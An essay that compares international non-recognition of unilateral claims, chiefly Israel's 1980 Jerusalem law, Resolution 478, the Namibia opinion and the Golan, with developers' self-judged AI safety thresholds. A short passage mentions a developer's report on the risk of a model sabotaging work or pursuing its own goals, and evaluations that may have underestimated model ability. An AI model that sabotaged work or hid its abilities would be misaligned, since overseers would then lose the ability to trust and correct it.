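# Non-recognition of unilateral claims, from Jerusalem in 1980 to AI safety thresholds

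## What recognition is, and three questions to ask of a unilateral claim

In 1980 Israel's parliament passed a law declaring Jerusalem, complete and united, the capital of Israel. The United Nations Security Council responded in Resolution 478 that it would not recognise the law. In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a danger threshold in the company's own safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). Both announcements were unilateral, in that one party made a claim about a matter in which many others had a stake, and the others had to decide how to respond. Governments have been refusing to recognise such claims for about a century, and a body of law sets out when they must refuse. People outside an AI company have hardly any settled practice for responding to its announcements.

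### Recognition and its refusal

In international law, recognition is a state's or an institution's acceptance that a situation has a certain legal status, with the consequences that follow. According to *Recognition of states and governments* (Crawford 2019), lawyers mostly use the word for accepting that an entity is a state, or that a regime is the government entitled to act for it. But states react to each other's claims of every kind, and a reaction can carry legal weight. When Denmark and Norway disputed eastern Greenland, a declaration by the Norwegian foreign minister, Nils Ihlen, counted against Norway as acceptance of Denmark's title.

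Non-recognition is a deliberate refusal to accept a claimed status as valid, even where the facts behind it are plain. Governments refuse for different reasons and often do not give them. The lawyer Colin Warbrick, whose list Crawford repeats, found five things a government might mean when it says, without explanation, that it does not recognise a state. It may be taking no view. It may privately think the entity is a state but withhold recognition for political advantage. It may believe that recognition would be unlawful or premature, which is the only one of the five meanings that actually denies statehood. The last two are that it may be obliged not to recognise the entity, either by custom or treaty or by the Security Council.

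Lawyers have long disagreed about how much a refusal to recognise changes. On the constitutive view, an entity becomes a state in law only when other states recognise it. Hersch Lauterpacht, the most careful defender of this view, argued that somebody has to decide whether a new community meets the conditions of statehood, and that without an impartial international body the decision falls to existing states. On the declaratory view, the entity is a state once it meets the conditions, and recognition only acknowledges the fact. Crawford rejects the constitutive view for reasons that are hard to answer. If recognition creates states, it is unclear how many recognitions are needed, whether a state can exist for France but not for Brazil, and whether a government that withholds recognition may annex the place on the ground that no state is there. Governments also do not behave as if recognition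 created states. Some Arab states that deny recognition to Israel, for example, have long held it to account under humanitarian and human rights law, which binds it as a state. Crawford does concede that there is little use in insisting that Somaliland is a state if nobody will deal with it as one.

### The duty not to recognise

Governments are usually free to decide whether to recognise a claim. The exception is based on an old maxim that an unlawful act does not create rights for whoever commits it (*ex injuria jus non oritur*). Without such a rule, a state could seize a province, build roads, move in officials and wait for others to get used to treating it as the owner. Diplomats use the term "facts on the ground" for such changes, which one side makes before the dispute is settled and which make reversal harder. The modern practice of refusing recognition dates from January 1932, when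 US Secretary of State Henry Stimson responded to Japan's conquest of Manchuria by declaring that his government would not recognise any situation brought about by means contrary to the 1928 treaty against war. This position became known as the Stimson doctrine.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote the rule into Article 41 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Article 41 applies to serious breaches of peremptory norms, the few rules that states cannot set aside by agreement, such as the bans on aggression, genocide and slavery. A breach is serious when it is a gross or systematic failure to comply. After such a breach, states must cooperate by lawful means to end it, and they must not recognise the resulting situation as lawful or help maintain it.

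In its commentary, in the United Nations' *Particular consequences of a serious breach of an obligation under this chapter*, the Commission admitted that the duty to cooperate might go further than existing law. It had no such doubts about non-recognition, which it called the minimum necessary response. The duty covers conduct as well as words, since a government can accept an annexation without announcing it, for instance by asking the annexing power's permission to open a consulate. It binds every state, including the wrongdoer, which cannot cure its breach by recognising its own gains. Even the victim's consent does not by itself lift the duty, because the wrongdoer may have extracted it and because the breach concerns everyone. The ban on assistance goes further than non-recognition, so a state that sold fuel to an occupying army could be in breach even if it protested that the occupation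 was illegal and never recognised it.

The Commission's main example is Kuwait. In August 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait and declared a "comprehensive and eternal merger" with it. The Security Council decided in Resolution 662 that the annexation had no legal validity, and called on states to avoid any dealing that others might read as direct or indirect recognition. No state recognised the annexation. An American-led army ended Iraq's rule the next year, so the case is better evidence that states can agree to refuse recognition than that refusal reverses an annexation.

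The duty also has limits. It arises only where a breach leaves behind a claim to some status that others could accept or refuse. A massacre may be as grave a breach as an annexation, but it does not usually produce a claim to title. A state that refuses to recognise a claim can still acknowledge that the claim exists. In 2020 an arbitral tribunal hearing Ukraine's case against Russia over the waters around Crimea found that the General Assembly resolutions on which Ukraine relied did not stop it from acknowledging a dispute over Crimea's status. The United Nations excerpts this decision alongside the article.

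### The Namibia opinion

The fullest account of what non-recognition requires is the International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971* (1971). South Africa had governed Namibia, then called South West Africa, under a League of Nations mandate. The UN General Assembly terminated the mandate in 1966, but South Africa stayed. In Resolution 276 of 1970, the Security Council declared South Africa's continued presence illegal and its acts on Namibia's behalf invalid, and called on all states to refrain from dealings inconsistent with that declaration. It then asked the Court what legal consequences followed for other states.

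That depended on whether the resolution was binding. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, but many Council resolutions only urge or recommend. One argument before the Court was that Article 25 covers only enforcement measures under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter on sanctions and the use of force. The Court rejected this because Articles 48 and 49 already make enforcement measures binding, so Article 25 would be redundant on that reading. Another argument was that the phrase "calls upon" only exhorts states and does not bind them. The Court said that deciding whether a resolution binds requires examining its terms, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions the Council invoked, and any other circumstances that help determine its legal consequences. In an earlier resolution on Namibia, the Council had expressly recalled members'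 obligations under Article 25, and the Court concluded that the key paragraphs of Resolution 276 were binding despite the words "calls upon". The test lists what to examine but gives no rule for cases in which these factors support different conclusions.

The International Court of Justice was plain about how little a declaration does unaided. Calling a situation illegal "does not by itself put an end to it", the judges wrote, and can only be a first step. (South Africa left in 1990.) But members could not carry on as though the Council had made no declaration. By 11 votes to 4 the Court held that they had to recognise the illegality of South Africa's presence and avoid any dealings that implied the contrary or helped to sustain it. In detail, they were

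- to make no treaties with South Africa where it purported to act for Namibia, and to stop applying existing bilateral ones on Namibia that involved active cooperation between governments;
- to send no diplomatic missions whose jurisdiction included Namibia, and to withdraw any consular agents already there;
- to enter no economic dealings with South Africa, on Namibia's behalf, that might entrench its authority over the territory.

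None of this required states to break off relations with South Africa itself. They could keep an embassy in Pretoria, provided they made clear that this did not mean they recognized its authority over Namibia. States outside the UN were not bound by the Charter, but the Court warned that if they dealt with South Africa over Namibia, they could not expect the UN or its members to treat the results as valid.

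The Court then held that non-recognition should not deprive the people of Namibia of the benefits of international cooperation, an exception later courts have relied on. South Africa's official acts there were invalid, except for acts such as registering births, deaths and marriages, whose effects others could ignore "only to the detriment of the inhabitants". Humanitarian treaties also stayed in force. English judges have reasoned similarly. In a case about Ciskei, one of the nominally independent homelands that South Africa created under apartheid, Lord Donaldson distinguished placing a government outside the law from treating its people as outlaws who could not marry or buy goods on credit. But the exception covers only private life. Crawford describes a later English case in which a Turkish airline wanted to fly between Britain and the unrecognised Turkish republic in northern Cyprus.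 The judge upheld the government's refusal of a permit because regulating international flights is a public act, not part of the residents' day-to-day affairs.

### Facts that need acceptance and facts that do not

South Africa's soldiers and officials were in Namibia whatever the Court decided, but whether South Africa had a right to keep them there was a different kind of question. Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, gave philosophers terms for this difference. A brute fact, such as that Mount Everest has snow near the summit or that a hydrogen atom has one electron, holds whatever anyone thinks. An institutional fact, such as that a certain piece of paper is a five-dollar bill, holds only because people have an institution, money, and accept that paper of this kind counts as money within it. Institutional facts are still not matters of taste, and someone who denies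 that the bill is worth five dollars is wrong as long as the institution stands.

The two sorts of fact go with two ways of using words. Searle explains in *Human Social Reality and Language* that an assertion is supposed to match a world that exists independently of it, and is true or false depending on whether it does. A declaration makes something the case by representing it as the case. For example, when a chairman says that the meeting is adjourned, it is adjourned if the others accept his authority. A successful declaration creates a status, which carries rights, duties and permissions. Israel's law on Jerusalem was a declaration in this sense, while Anthropic's statement about Claude Opus 4.6 was, at least on its face, an assertion.

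Territorial law fits Searle's scheme less neatly than money does. Crawford points out that a state's title to land does not depend on other states accepting it case by case. This is consistent with Searle's scheme if states accept the body of rules, which then settles particular titles whether or not every government agrees with the result.

Many claims mix the two sorts of fact. Flynn argues in *A Realer Institutional Reality* that institutions often rest on shared beliefs about what is true, as well as on shared acceptance, and that these beliefs justify the status. A medical licence, for example, is an institutional fact, but people honour it because they believe its holder is able to practise medicine. If that belief turned out to be false, the licence would still be formally valid until somebody revoked it, but the reason for respecting it would be gone.

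### What a safety threshold is

An AI safety threshold has this mixed character. It is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, at which a developer says it will add safeguards, report or stop. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with published safety policies in its 2025 survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Nine of those policies included capability thresholds. OpenAI, for instance, sets its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at the point where a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could have managed with the tools of 2021. A model that reaches this threshold must have robust safeguards before release. Whether a model has reached it is partly a brute fact about what novices can do with the model, while the company's obligation to act is an institutional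 fact.

The developer normally writes the threshold and also judges whether a model has reached it. Law has begun to address how thresholds are written. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that defines their thresholds, and signatories to the European Union's code of practice are expected to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one not yet reached. The developer still chooses the levels in both cases.

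Most of the evidence stays inside the company. Its staff test models that outsiders cannot yet use, and a full account of how a model performed on weapons questions could help someone build a weapon. The company also has commercial and security reasons to withhold results. In 2024 Anthropic committed to publishing key information about its evaluations, leaving out "sensitive details", and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on redactions from its risk reports and on external review of them. Outsiders therefore depend on the company even to learn of weaknesses in the testing. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, but readers could not check this.

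In its February 2026 announcement, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of a threshold for AI research, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing it would have obliged the company to set out the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Despite its determination, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

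### Three questions

An outsider can ask three questions about a unilateral claim of either kind. Is the claim true? Does the claimed status follow? What should others do as a result?

The first question is whether the claim is true, because some claims are wholly or partly about brute facts. A capability claim, which says that a system can do something, is true or false regardless of who accepts it. The same goes for much of a safety claim, in which a developer states that a risk is below some level or that its safeguards are sufficient. The Court had almost no trouble with this question in the Namibia case. South Africa offered further evidence about the aims of its racial policy, but the judges declined it because the laws were on the public record and the intentions behind them did not matter.

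When the facts are in doubt, a refusal to recognise may or may not be evidence about them. Crawford recounts an arbitration over Costa Rica in which Britain relied on concessions from the former regime of Federico Tinoco, which Britain had never recognised. The arbitrator, William Howard Taft, accepted that non-recognition is usually good evidence that a government lacks real control of its country. But he held that it loses much of that weight when other governments refused recognition because they disliked how the regime came to power, rather than because they had looked into whether it governed. Taft examined the record and found that Tinoco had governed the country.

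A factual claim can be true without establishing the status claimed. South Africa controlled Namibia but had no title to it. A status claim is a claim that something counts as part of a category with consequences. It has to be judged against the category's rules, and it matters who wrote those rules and how clearly. In April 2026 Anthropic reworded its threshold for AI research after readers noticed that it could be read in two ways. It could mean AI doubling the pace of progress in overall AI capabilities, as the company intended, or AI doubling the productivity of researchers. The same test results could place a model below the threshold under the first meaning and above it under the second.

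The answers to the other two questions do not by themselves settle what others should do. The Court held South Africa liable for its acts in Namibia because it physically controlled the territory, whether or not it had title. The Court also treated the birth certificates South Africa issued there as valid, even though its administration was unlawful. Similarly, someone who doubts a developer's safety claim can do more than accept or reject it. A ministry might ask for the evidence, pay for its own test, keep the model out of sensitive work, or continue using it for correspondence while the doubt remains.

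## Jerusalem in 1980: the Security Council rejects Israel's Basic Law

Between 1948 and 1967, Israel held the west of Jerusalem and Jordan held the east. Israel captured the east and the rest of the West Bank in the war of June 1967, and then redrew the city's limits. According to Adalah's *Basic Law*, a summary by a legal centre for the Arab minority in Israel, the government decided to annex about 70,500 dunams (70.5 square kilometres) to the north, east and south. It used a new clause in an existing ordinance, which let it apply Israeli law anywhere in what had been British-ruled Palestine. Most of the annexed land had never been part of the Jordanian city. ECF's *Basic Law*, from an Israeli policy institute, puts the West Bank territory that Israel added to Jerusalem at 64 square kilometres, not counting East Jerusalem itself.

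### Thirteen years of objections

In July 1967 the UN General Assembly declared Israel's measures invalid and called on it to rescind them. The Security Council took the same position in Resolution 252 of 1968 and again in Resolution 298 of 1971. Egypt's ambassador later summarised the Council's resolutions in a speech printed in the UN Security Council's *2245th Meeting* (1980). By his account, the Council had affirmed that no state may acquire territory by conquest. It had also treated Israel's expropriation of land, transfers of population and legislation to absorb the Arab part of the city as totally invalid. In almost every resolution it had rebuked Israel for ignoring the earlier ones.

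In March 1980 the Council addressed the same issue in Resolution 465, this time unanimously. It determined that Israel's measures to change the status of the occupied territories, "including Jerusalem, or any part thereof", had no legal validity, and that settling Israelis there violated the Fourth Geneva Convention, the 1949 treaty that protects civilians in war and under occupation. President Carter almost immediately regretted the US vote in favour. In *Israeli Settlements and the Status of Jerusalem*, he explained that he had approved it on the understanding that all references to Jerusalem would be removed, and that because of a failure of communication the United States had voted yes instead of abstaining. He wrote the same in a personal letter to Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, according to the US State Department's *345. Editorial Note*. But the US ambassador to the UN, Donald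 McHenry, told reporters that the Council had no provision for changing a vote, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported in *McHenry Says the U.S. Will Not Initiate a Move to Correct*. The finding and the US vote for it therefore stood.

### The June warning and the July law

In May 1980 a member of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, introduced a bill to declare Jerusalem the country's permanent capital. The Organization of the Islamic Conference, a group of Muslim-majority states, asked the Security Council to act before the bill passed. On 30 June the Council adopted Resolution 476 by 14 votes to none, with the United States abstaining. The Council reconfirmed that measures purporting to alter Jerusalem's status were null and void, and urgently called on Israel to stop taking them. In paragraph 6 the Council said that if Israel did not comply, it would examine "practical ways and means" under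 the UN Charter to make the resolution effective.

The members disagreed about what they had promised. In the UN Security Council's *2242nd Meeting* (1980), Norway's ambassador denied that paragraph 6 referred to sanctions or force under Chapter VII of the Charter, and Britain's ambassador denied that it committed his government to any specific action. Pakistan's ambassador, speaking for the Islamic states, replied in effect that Chapter VII contained the only practical means available.

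McHenry accepted that unilateral acts to change the city's character were inconsistent with international law. He abstained because he thought the text quoted selectively from Resolution 242, the 1967 formula that pairs Israel's withdrawal from occupied land with its right to secure and recognised boundaries. He also thought it impractical to tell Israel to undo what it had already done.

The Knesset passed the law on 30 July as a Basic Law. Israel has no single written constitution, and its Basic Laws serve many of the functions of one. The Knesset (1980) declared Jerusalem, complete and united, the capital of Israel and the seat of its president, parliament, government and supreme court. It also promised to protect the holy places and every religion's access to them, gave the city an annual grant, and told state authorities to prioritize its development. The short text does not mention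 boundaries, sovereignty or annexation. The claim to the east depends on the words "complete and united", which ECF reads as implicitly covering both East Jerusalem and the land Israel added to it. According to Adalah, it was not until 2000 that the Knesset amended the law to limit changes to the city's area and jurisdiction.

### The argument in the Council

When the Council met again on 20 August, no speaker questioned whether the Knesset had passed the law, and Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, gave the date himself. The dispute was over the law's effect, though Israel and its critics both held, for opposite reasons, that it had changed nothing. Blum told the Council that the Knesset had merely reaffirmed an existing position, since Jerusalem had been Israel's capital for more than three decades. Britain's delegate said that Israel's rights in the east had never gone beyond those of an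 occupying power, so the law could not change the legal situation "in any way whatsoever". The US State Department's *399. Editorial Note* later stated that the law effectively made the city the capital *de jure*, a reading that neither Blum nor the British delegate had defended.

Blum's case for the capital was mainly historical. He argued that Jerusalem had known many rulers but only the Jewish people had ever made it their capital, and that Jews had been a majority of its residents for the roughly 150 years covered by modern statistics. He contrasted the free access to holy places that Israel had guaranteed since 1967 with the years of what he called Jordanian occupation. The legal implication was that Israel had not taken the east from a rightful owner, since Jordan had been only an occupier too.

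Most of what Blum said could be true without answering the objection. The institutions he listed had made Jerusalem their seat while Jordan still held the east, so their presence is little evidence of title to the part Israel took in 1967. A Jewish majority in the city as a whole also does not show that a state may acquire land by war. The French ambassador said that an occupying power is legally bound to preserve the demographic, economic and cultural character of the area it occupies, and that measures to absorb the occupied part of Jerusalem broke that rule. France therefore considered the law null and void.

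Blum also complained that the Council had devoted 34 of its 60 meetings that year to the Arab-Israeli conflict while giving only cursory attention to Afghanistan and South-East Asia. He saw the debate as part of a campaign by states that wanted to wreck Israel's 1979 peace treaty with Egypt. He said that united Jerusalem had been and would remain the capital of Israel, whatever the Council adopted. The complaint about selective attention had some force, and the Americans made a version of it too, but it did not undermine the legal finding, because the Council could examine Israel too often and still be right about it.

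The Islamic and Arab delegates agreed that the law was void and that East Jerusalem must return to Arab sovereignty, but they disagreed on how far the city's status was open to negotiation. Pakistan's ambassador said it was already settled and non-negotiable. Egypt, which had made peace with Israel and was negotiating with it over autonomy for the Palestinians, was more flexible. Its ambassador spoke of integrating the main city services as a step towards a special regime for the whole of Jerusalem, with access for all three monotheistic faiths. He also said that the new law left Egypt no choice but to delay the autonomy talks. He still argued that governments should refuse to recognise Jerusalem as Israel's capital, or any other unilateral measure in the city, because nothing could make illegal acts legitimate.

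The US Secretary of State, Edmund Muskie, came to New York to explain why his government abstained. He told the Council that nobody could settle the city's status just by declaring it and that "it must be agreed to by the parties", and he meant this to apply to both the Knesset and the Council. The United States would not vote against the text because it had asked all sides to avoid unilateral steps. But it would not support a text that failed to reaffirm Resolution 242 and that censured Israel without mentioning violence against Israelis. Muskie most sharply criticized the request that states move their embassies, which he called "a disruptive attempt to dictate to other nations".

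Zehdi Terzi, the representative of the Palestine Liberation Organization, asked Muskie to name the parties to the talks he was defending. The talks involved Egypt, Israel and the United States, and Terzi denied that such a group could decide the future of Jerusalem's people. This was a good answer to the American position in 1980. A rule that only agreement can settle the city's status protects everyone with a stake in it only if they all take part in the talks. Terzi's objection does not support Israel's law, since the Knesset had consulted even fewer of them.

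### What the Council adopted

This meeting produced the UN Security Council's *Resolution 478 (1980)*, which has seven numbered paragraphs. In paragraph 1 the Council censured Israel "in the strongest terms" for enacting the law and for refusing to comply with earlier resolutions. Censure is blame, with no legal consequence of its own. By censuring the enactment, the Council acknowledged that it had taken place. The Council also put "basic law" in quotation marks throughout, to refer to the statute without accepting its title.

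Paragraph 2 had more practical importance. In it, the Council affirmed that enacting the Basic Law violated international law and did not affect the continued application of the Fourth Geneva Convention in Jerusalem or the other territories occupied since 1967. On this view, Palestinians in East Jerusalem kept the Convention's protection, and Israel kept an occupier's duties.

In paragraph 3 the Council determined that all Israeli measures which altered or purported to alter the city's character and status, and the new law in particular, were "null and void" and that Israel must rescind them immediately. The Council considered the law to have no effect in international law, but the demand for repeal still made sense because Israeli ministries and courts could go on applying it until the Knesset repealed it.

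In paragraph 4, the Council called the measure a serious obstruction to peace in the Middle East. In paragraph 5, it decided not to recognise the law, or any further Israeli step that relied on it to change the city's character and status. It called on all member states to accept this decision, and on states with diplomatic missions in the city to withdraw them. In the last two paragraphs, it asked the Secretary-General to report on implementation before 15 November and kept the matter on its agenda.

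Fourteen of the fifteen members voted in favour. France's ambassador described the resolution as essentially a refusal to recognise the Israeli law. The Council had already told Israel several times that its measures in Jerusalem were invalid, but now it also set out how other governments should treat the claim made in the law.

Thirty-five states had wanted much stronger measures. Their draft, reproduced in the UN Security Council's *Summary Statement by the Secretary-General on Matters of Which the Security Council* (1980), described Israel's action as a threat to international peace and security, the condition that allows enforcement under the Charter. It called on all UN members to break off economic and military relations with Israel. It also asked states not to deal with the Israeli institutions established in Jerusalem, which would have been much harder for governments than moving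 an embassy, because the president, the ministries, the parliament and the supreme court were all there.

Tunisia's delegate introduced the draft but did not press for an immediate vote, explaining that the sponsors wanted the widest possible support. They had little choice, because Muskie said that the United States would vote against any sanctions under Chapter VII, and a vote against by a permanent member blocks a resolution. After bargaining, the Council adopted a text that refused to recognize the Basic Law but imposed no penalty. East Germany's delegate called it the minimum the Council should do, and the Soviet ambassador, who had also been ready to vote for sanctions, blamed Washington for their absence.

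### How much of it was binding

Muskie told the Council that the request to withdraw embassies was "not binding" and "without force". He did not say this of the decision not to recognise the law, which has a different legal footing. In its Namibia opinion, the International Court of Justice said that whether a resolution is binding should be judged from its terms, the discussions behind it, the Charter provisions the Council invoked and any other relevant circumstances.

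The resolution's wording supports treating the refusal of recognition as binding. "Determines" and "decides" are the language of decision, and Article 25 obliges members to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. In paragraph 5 the Council called on members only to "accept" this one. Terzi said he would have preferred "accept and carry out", but he found "accept" satisfactory. The omission probably makes little difference, because if paragraph 5 contains a decision, the Charter already obliges members to carry it out.

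The embassy request uses the same verb, "calls upon", which the Court had refused to treat as a mere exhortation. But the Council nowhere *decided* that the embassies must go. It had just decided to refuse recognition when it asked members to accept that decision, whereas its request that some of them move their diplomats went beyond what it had decided.

The discussions do not support the argument that countries were obliged to move their embassies. Muskie gave his opinion before the vote, and none of the Council members who spoke afterwards (the Soviet Union, Britain and France) responded to it. Their silence is weak evidence that they agreed, particularly since they had other things to say, but nobody on the Council put the opposite view on record. Jordan's delegate, who had no vote, expressed an "earnest hope" that the remaining embassies would leave. That is unusual wording for a legal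 duty, although he then appealed to those countries' respect for international law.

The Council cited no specific article in Resolution 478 and referred only to the Charter's "relevant provisions". That is a weaker basis than in the Namibia case, where the Council had expressly recalled Article 25 in an earlier resolution. Resolution 478 could still be binding without invoking Chapter VII, because the Court had held that Article 25 is not limited to enforcement measures. The most important of the other circumstances is that the Council was dealing with territory taken by force, where it had for twelve years found the underlying measures invalid.

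There is a good case that the decision not to recognise the law binds UN members, but it is doubtful that the embassy request does so on its own. The two are harder to separate in practice, because a government that kept its embassy in Jerusalem after August 1980 would have had to explain why this did not imply acceptance of the capital Israel had just declared. It might have tried a disclaimer of the kind the Court allowed for embassies in Pretoria, but nobody had disputed that Pretoria belonged to South Africa.

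### The thirteen embassies

No government with an embassy in Jerusalem tried that. In the summer of 1980, the Netherlands and twelve Latin American or Caribbean states had missions there. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Secretary-General under Security Council resolution 478 (1980)* lists ten states that still had missions in the city when the Council voted, and three that had already announced their withdrawal. The dates below are when governments wrote to the Secretary-General that they had decided to leave. The report does not date the moves themselves.

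| State | Decision announced or notified, 1980 |
|---|---|
| Chile, Ecuador, Venezuela | Before the vote on 20 August |
| El Salvador | 22 August |
| Costa Rica, Panama | 26 August |
| Colombia | 28 August |
| Bolivia, Haiti, Netherlands | 29 August |
| Guatemala | 5 September |
| Dominican Republic, Uruguay | 9 September |

All ten remaining states had therefore agreed, within three weeks of the vote, to move their embassies out of Jerusalem. States rarely comply so completely with a request from the Council, and the resolution clearly contributed to their decisions. The Permanent Mission of the Dominican Republic to the United Nations (1980) wrote that its government was moving the embassy in accordance with the resolution.

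But the resolution was only one cause. Three governments had decided to move their missions before it was adopted, and Uruguay may have been close to doing the same. *Note verbale dated 9 September 1980 from the Permanent Mission of Uruguay* (1980), addressed to the Secretary-General, cites both the resolution and a recommendation that Uruguay's National Security Council had made on 7 August. That recommendation may explain why the Egyptian and Jordanian delegates were already thanking Uruguay on 20 August, although the Secretary-General counted it among the ten countries that still had missions in place. Blum alleged that Arab states and their supporters had used threats and coercion against a number of countries over Jerusalem. He named none of them, so the charge is hard to assess, but a government worried about its relations with the Arab world would have had reason to move its mission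 whether or not it thought the Council's request was binding.

The Council's refusal affected even embassies in the part of Jerusalem that Israel had held before 1967. *Letter dated 29 August 1980 from the Permanent Representative of the Netherlands* (Scheltema, 1980) gave the Dutch embassy's old location as "West-Jerusalem", and the Dominican embassy was in the west too. The Council had refused to accept a change in the status of Jerusalem as a whole, and the Israeli law made no distinction between the two halves. Some members also had an older reason for treating the city as a single question. Norway's ambassador had reminded the Council in June that General Assembly resolutions from the 1940s gave all of Jerusalem a special status and an international regime.

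Israel, however, did not comply with the demand addressed to it. On 6 October the Secretary-General asked its government for comments on the resolution's implementation. In its reply of 4 November, the government repeated that only the Jewish people had ever made Jerusalem its capital and that all religions there enjoyed full freedom. It said it hoped other nations would respect the undivided city as Israel's capital, but did not address the demand to rescind the law.

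## How far states have kept to non-recognition of Israeli measures since 1980

In December 1981, little more than a year after the last embassies left Jerusalem, Israel made a similar claim when the Knesset extended Israeli law to the Golan Heights, a plateau that Israel had captured from Syria in 1967. Other governments have now had more than four decades to maintain or abandon their refusal to recognize the two claims.

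### The Golan Heights

The Knesset passed the Golan law in a single day, 14 December 1981. The law applied Israeli "law, jurisdiction and administration" to the plateau, but its drafters avoided the word "annexation". Three days later the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 497, with the United States voting in favour this time. The Council decided that the law was "null and void and without international legal effect", demanded that Israel rescind it, and determined that the Fourth Geneva Convention continued to apply on the Golan. Unlike in Resolution 478, the Council gave other governments no instructions, so they had to infer from this decision that they should not treat the law as valid.

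The Council had also promised to meet by 5 January 1982 to consider "appropriate measures" if Israel did not comply. It met, but on 20 January the United States vetoed a draft that called for such measures. The General Assembly then recommended, by 86 votes to 21 with 34 abstentions, that members cut off aid, trade and diplomatic relations with Israel. Israel's main partners ignored the recommendation. The United States had earlier penalised Israel by suspending a new agreement on strategic cooperation.

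For the next 37 years no other government accepted Israel's claim to the Golan. In the 1990s several Israeli governments negotiated with Syria over withdrawing from it in return for peace. Those talks are some evidence that Syria kept its title after the 1981 law, although Syria would presumably have insisted on getting the land back whatever the Security Council had said. The talks failed, and Israel went on governing and settling the Golan as part of its own territory.

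On 25 March 2019 President Trump signed a proclamation recognising the Golan Heights as part of Israel, citing Israel's need to protect itself from Syria and other threats in the region. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, argued more generally that a country which starts a war of aggression and loses territory cannot claim it back. Self-defence entitles a state to repel an attack, and perhaps to hold land until the danger passes, but the Security Council had treated the acquisition of territory by war as inadmissible without considering who had started it. Allowing a claim of self-defence to confer title would also weaken the rule, because most conquerors would make that claim.

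The other fourteen members of the Council rejected the American decision on the Golan when they met two days later. President Biden did not revoke it, and by the end of 2024 no other state had followed. Non-recognition is easy to maintain on the Golan because governments do not have to decide whether to put an embassy there, and one that wants to please Israel or the United States can do so more visibly by putting its embassy in Jerusalem.

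### From two embassies to none

Costa Rica moved its embassy back to Jerusalem in 1982, and El Salvador did the same in 1984. The General Assembly regularly deplored their presence, but both embassies stayed until August 2006, shortly after Israel's war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. Costa Rica's president, Óscar Arias, said he was correcting a historic error that had lost his country the friendship of almost the whole Arab world. No country then had an embassy in Jerusalem until May 2018.

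Arias's explanation suggests that the Council's request worked partly because others penalized states that ignored it. The legal position was the same in 2006 as in 1982, when Costa Rica moved its embassy back to Jerusalem, but the government's view of its interests had changed.

In 1995 Congress passed a law requiring the United States to move its embassy to Jerusalem, but the law allowed the president to postpone the move for six months at a time on grounds of national security, and successive presidents did so. American officials also applied non-recognition to passports, listing the place of birth of US citizens born in Jerusalem as "Jerusalem", with no country. One family challenged this practice up to the Supreme Court, which held in 2015 that the president alone decides whom and what the United States recognises.

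### The American recognition of 2017

On 6 December 2017 Trump announced that the United States recognised Jerusalem as Israel's capital and would move its embassy there. He called this no more than "a recognition of reality", since Israel's parliament, supreme court and ministries were all in the city. But he took no position on the boundaries of Israeli sovereignty in Jerusalem, which he left to the parties. His recognition therefore did not necessarily extend to the "complete and united" Jerusalem that the 1980 law declared Israel's capital.

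Egypt put a draft resolution to the Security Council that did not name the United States. It said that decisions purporting to alter Jerusalem's character, status or demographic composition had no legal effect and must be rescinded, and it called on all states not to establish diplomatic missions in the city. On 18 December 2017, fourteen members voted for the draft and the United States vetoed it. The United States had abstained on much the same request in 1980, but in 2017 it was protecting its own decision to recognize Jerusalem as Israel's capital.

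After the veto in the Council, the General Assembly adopted a very similar text on 21 December as Resolution ES-10/19, by 128 votes to 9 with 35 abstentions. Trump had threatened to cut aid to countries that voted in favour, and the US ambassador, Nikki Haley, had told members that Washington would remember how they voted. These threats may explain some of the abstentions, and why some of the other 21 members did not vote. Guatemala, Honduras, the Marshall Islands, Micronesia, Nauru, Palau and Togo joined the United States and Israel in voting against.

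An Assembly resolution of this kind is a recommendation. It could restate the Council's 1980 decision, which remained in force, but could not oblige the United States to change course. The United States opened its embassy on 14 May 2018, in a building partly in the strip that neither Israel nor Jordan controlled before 1967. In September 2018 Palestine sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, arguing that the treaty on diplomatic relations requires an embassy to be on the territory of the state that receives it. The Court had not ruled by the end of 2024.

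### Ten embassies by October 2026

Somaliland's embassy in Jerusalem, opened in June 2026, was the eighth there according to *Somaliland opens embassy in Jerusalem* (2026), an AFP report in New Vision that names the other seven. Nauru, which now calls itself Naoero (The Jewish Press, *Pacific Island Nation Nauru Opens Embassy in Jerusalem*, 2026), opened the ninth on 7 September, according to i24NEWS's *Nauru opens embassy in Jerusalem* (2026). Colombia opened its embassy on 14 October 2026, and Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, called it the tenth at the ceremony, according to Eichner's *Colombia opens embassy in Jerusalem, marking dramatic diplomatic turnaround after Petro era* (2026). The third column below gives each government's vote on Resolution ES-10/19.

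| Government | Embassy in Jerusalem | Vote in December 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | May 2018 | Against |
| Guatemala | May 2018 | Against |
| Kosovo | March 2021 | Not a UN member |
| Honduras | June 2021 | Against |
| Papua New Guinea | September 2023 | In favour |
| Paraguay | May to September 2018, and again from December 2024 | Abstained |
| Fiji | September 2025 | Abstained |
| Somaliland | June 2026 | Not a UN member |
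| Nauru | September 2026 | Against |
| Colombia | October 2026 | Abstained |

Eight of the ten with embassies in Jerusalem are among the 193 members of the United Nations. Naharnet's *Colombia opens embassy to Israel in Jerusalem* (2026), also from AFP, describes the list as small but growing, with most embassies still in Tel Aviv. Growth has lately been faster, with six of the ten embassies open by the end of 2024, more than six years after the American move, and the other four opening in the thirteen months from September 2025. Sa'ar said that the Democratic Republic of Congo would open the eleventh and that another country would follow. i24NEWS's *Democratic Republic of Congo to open embassy in Jerusalem* (2026) reported that Congo had agreed to this in early September in return for an Israeli embassy in Kinshasa.

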